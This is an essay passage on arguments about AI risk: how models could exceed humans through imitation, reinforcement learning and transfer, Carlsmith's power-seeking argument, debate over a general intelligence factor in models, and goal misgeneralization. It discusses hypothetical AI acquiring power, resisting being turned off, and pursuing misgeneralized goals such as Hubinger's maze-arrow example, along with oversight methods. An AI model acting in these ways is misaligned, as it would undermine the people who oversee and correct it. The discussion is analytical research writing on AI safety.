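(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

across the test questions is positive. Here r is how well each expert answers a question, and g is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote. If a lawyer is right 90% of the time on a legal question and a physicist 30%, and the lawyer wrote 80% of the text, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the physicist wrote 80%, it is −0.36. People therefore have to write more about what they know than about what they don't.

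A model might also combine knowledge that is spread across different people. If one expert knows where an inventor was born and another knows who governs that town, a model that learned from both could name who governs the inventor's birthplace. A task that requires both law and cryptography may be easier for a model that is only competent at each than for a specialist in one. Running a company involves many such combinations, so a model with broad knowledge could make some decisions better than most executives without surpassing human specialists at any part of the work. All three methods still start from what the sources collectively know.

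### What reinforcement learning adds

Imitation trains a model to make the choices people commonly make, whereas reinforcement learning makes successful choices more common. Suppose 1% of players sacrifice a piece in a certain position and win 70% of the time, while everyone else makes a safe move and wins 50% of the time. An imitator at low temperature will always choose the safe move. A model that learns from results will occasionally try the sacrifice, win more often with it, and come to prefer it. AlphaZero learned in roughly this way, without imitating people, and became much stronger than any human player.

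The method works only if the reward scores the better choice higher and the model makes that choice at least occasionally. Chess easily meets both conditions. A chief executive's job may meet neither, because a model might never propose the better strategy, and people might take ten years to recognize that it was better.

For low-data jobs, a model's superhuman skill has to remain superhuman when it transfers. A model could become better than any person at mathematics through practice and carry over enough skill to write a competent business plan, but not an exceptional one. AlphaZero was superhuman but narrow, as were many of the other systems behind the grand challenges that *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* discusses. Most evidence of transfer from reinforcement learning shows only that a model got better at something outside its training. GPT-6 Astra may be an exception, since it learned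 the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than a typical person, but it may have practiced on similar ones.

### A lower standard for dangerous AI

An argument that AI is dangerous may not need to assume AI that exceeds people at nearly everything. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gives a six-premise argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

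Carlsmith's condition requires AI to outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that give significant power to whoever does them well. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The AI can be made up of many smaller systems, as long as together they automate the tasks almost completely. It could be worse than humans at everything else. Carlsmith deliberately set the standard low, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

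Transfer matters less for this condition than for any of the three claims about exceeding humans. A program can check whether an attack on a computer succeeded, so developers can train an AI to hack by letting it practice. They can do the same for parts of science and engineering. Strategy is much harder to train directly, but an AI might not need it to meet the condition.

Carlsmith also requires the AI to plan and to have what he calls strategic awareness. Its plans must draw on a model of the world good enough to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, modeled only the board. A system trained only to break into computers might learn a great deal about networks and almost nothing about governments. Broad training could therefore matter more for an AI's strategic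 awareness than for the skill that makes it powerful.

Carlsmith sees advantages for developers in both specialized and general systems. He borrows Garfinkel's comparison with a phone, which people carry even though its flashlight and camera are worse than the best separate ones, because it is easier than carrying several devices. But a system that can do one kind of biology and cannot hack or persuade might be just as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. For jobs like chief executive, Carlsmith agrees with Ngo that the shortage of data may push developers toward general training.

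### Whether "more intelligent" describes one quantity

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, objected that human abilities tend to correlate, while an AI's abilities may not. A person who is good at one kind of reasoning is usually above average at others, so calling her intelligent is informative. The same word could be misleading for a system that proves theorems but can't plan a meeting. If an AI's abilities don't correlate, "more intelligent than humans" may not describe a single quantity.

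The psychologist Charles Spearman found the human pattern by comparing people's scores on many mental tests, and inferred a common factor, now called g, that partly predicts performance on all of them. *General intelligence*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, distinguishes g from the ability that lets humans learn many more subjects than chimpanzees can. Differences between people need not reflect what people have in common. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* attributes much of the human g factor to people having almost the same mental architecture, including working vision, long-term memory and language. AI systems can lack one of these entirely.

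Carlsmith thinks we can compare things that differ in many ways. For example, a mansion can be better to live in than a shack. Such comparisons work when one thing is better in nearly every respect. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* similarly holds that arguments for an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever better AIs, are only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities.

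The comparison is harder when each side has large advantages. Suppose a model scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in office work, while people score 50 in both. With equal weights the model averages 60 and people 50. If office work counts for 80% of the total, the model averages 42 and people are ahead. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to measure generality by just such an average,

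E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is how well model M does on task t, and E averages over tasks drawn from some chosen distribution. Their measure doesn't assume that one hidden quantity called intelligence produces all the scores, but it still depends on which tasks are common in the distribution.

Garfinkel's objection is partly empirical, and researchers have looked for a g factor in AI. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 language models on 12 tests. They found strong evidence of a general factor, and models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Larger models scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or accumulated knowledge and practice.

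Greg Burnham of Epoch AI got a similar result from newer benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). The main difference between models was general capability. The next was how far they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models typically were.

These correlations count against the idea that AI abilities are unrelated, but they are weak evidence of transfer. A developer who uses more computing power, gathers more data and trains directly on every subject will produce a model that is better in all of them even without transfer. Many public models are also adapted from a few base models, which may make them more alike than unrelated people would be.

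The correlations also don't show that AI abilities are balanced the way human abilities are. Suppose three successive models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics, and 10, 20 and 30 in office work. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the latest model could still be far above people in mathematics and far below them in office work. A general factor describes how models differ from each other, while Garfinkel's objection is also about how models differ from people.

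Some tests do not correlate well with one another. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their scores on tests of science questions, programming, and finding names in text. ARC-AGI scores were a poor guide to the other results. Part of the mismatch may have nothing to do with intelligence, because voters on LMArena reward a pleasant style as well as ability.

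Fable 5.2's results on freelance projects and Epoch's own tasks showed that newer models' abilities are still uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that AI systems have exceeded human performance on advanced mathematics problems but sometimes failed at elementary ones. It adds that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that a system that makes strange mistakes may still have outstanding general intelligence, and that one with an excellent IQ test score may lack broad ability. We have to test an AI more widely than a person before we can say what it can do.

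*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces part of the disagreement to two views of intelligence. Realists believe in a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, and tend to see superintelligence as the main risk from AI. Pluralists believe in many abilities, each suited to particular surroundings. For example, desert ants find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would work poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists tend to worry about separate dangers in different fields.

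A pluralist could still accept that AI systems together will outperform people at nearly every task, because that claim compares performance one task at a time. Garfinkel's objection is stronger against the idea of one AI that is simply more intelligent than us. The objection also makes the order in which AI gains abilities more important, since an AI may far exceed people in some respects long before it matches them in others.

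### What the route changes later in the argument

The later premises of the second-species argument are about what AIs will try to do and whether people can control them. A general AI has to apply its skills in situations that nobody trained it for. Its developers also need its goals and conduct to carry over to those situations, but the goals may not carry over even if the skills do.

Carlsmith gives an example from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Developers train an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The AI may learn to look for the arrow. In a maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would then use its skill at solving mazes to reach the arrow instead of the exit.

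Something similar happened in Ackley and Littman's simulation of evolving creatures. Trees hid the creatures from predators, so the creatures evolved a strong attraction to trees. Some starved once they were too old to reproduce, because they would not leave the trees. Carlsmith also mentions people who use birth control, although evolution selected their ancestors for having descendants.

Direct training reduces this problem when the practice closely resembles the work. Developers can watch an AI driver at thousands of junctions and correct its behavior before it carries passengers. They cannot do this for an AI chief executive that generalizes from other tasks, because the lack of practice runs is the reason for using a general system. Its honesty with investors would have to carry over from work such as answering questions and fixing code.

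Direct training may be more dangerous in another respect. Carlsmith expects reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps to produce long-term goals by default. An AI with long-term goals has more reason to acquire power, because it has more time to use it. Training an AI on ten-year simulations of a company would reward long-term planning. A general system that had practiced only on tasks lasting an hour might have shorter-term goals, unless its goals also changed when someone put it in charge of a company.

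Specialized systems are also easier to predict, because each can do less. But Carlsmith notes that a well-coordinated set of them might behave like one general agent. People would then have to ask how the whole set behaves in unfamiliar situations, even after testing each system.

In 2020 Ngo and Christiano discussed how far developers should rely on generalization. Christiano tries to limit this reliance in his approach to AI safety. People, helped by other AIs, evaluate samples of an AI's actual work, and developers keep training the AI on those evaluations. The training changes with the work, so developers do not have to rely entirely on good behavior carrying over from earlier tasks.

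This is harder in the jobs that Ngo thought only general systems would soon be able to do. An evaluator can check whether a chief executive's report is accurate, but may need years to learn whether the strategy in it was wise. She might judge the strategy by its reasoning instead, if her AI assistants are good enough to find flaws in it. Continued training also corrects mistakes only after the AI makes them, which is too late if a single decision can do irreversible harm.
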